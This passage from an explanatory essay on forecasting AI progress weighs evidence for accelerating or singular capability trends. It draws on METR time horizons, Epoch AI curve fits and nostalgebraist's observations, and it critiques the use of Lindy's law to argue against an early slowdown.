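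Other companies' data and other measures show less of a break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve. METR finds that this curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The Techkoll article puts the speed-up in OpenAI's loss at four to ten times, depending on the fit, and reports that neither METR's nor Epoch AI's general capability index changes pace at that point. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Capabilities can therefore rise while loss barely moves.

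An earlier speed-up is easier to judge because more time has passed since it began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data and scored it on later data, which is a harder test than matching the data used in the fit. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. (Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.) Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the result is evidence for a new steady trend but doesn't rule out a singular one.

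In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist reports that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with roughly straight trends before and after each break. If AI were already producing a compounding speedup in its own development, a single company's progress should accelerate repeatedly. One acceleration at each company looks more like the two adopting the same method at different times.

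### Assuming an early slowdown

Even if the evidence for a singular curve is weak, AI progress may not flatten soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) argues that every exponential in the real world eventually bends into an S-curve, or sigmoid, but that the bend doesn't have to start just when someone analyses it.

The essay describes forecasters who made this mistake repeatedly. The United Nations kept predicting that countries' falling birth rates would level off, but they continued to fall. Year after year, energy forecasters expected solar power's growth to stall. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and favoured one that flattened, but the next model was far above it. Cotra, who joined METR, made a milder version of the same error. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, but by November METR had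 found a horizon of about a work week.

For anyone who doesn't know what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it survives another s years is T/(T + s). AI has improved rapidly for seven years, since about 2019, so the chance that the rapid improvement ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

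The rule depends heavily on when one assumes the trend began. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. Counting from then until May 2026, when the essay appeared, the chance of another change within two years, in either direction, rises to about 56 percent. Lindy's law would also have failed for population. In 1960 the fast hyperbola had held for about 260 years, so the rule would have given it only a 1 percent chance of ending within three years, but it did end in that time.

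The essay is right that anyone predicting a slowdown needs a reason for its timing, such as a limit on chips, electricity or the returns to research. The essay's rule doesn't support a singular curve either, because if the present doubling time continues, time horizons never become infinite.
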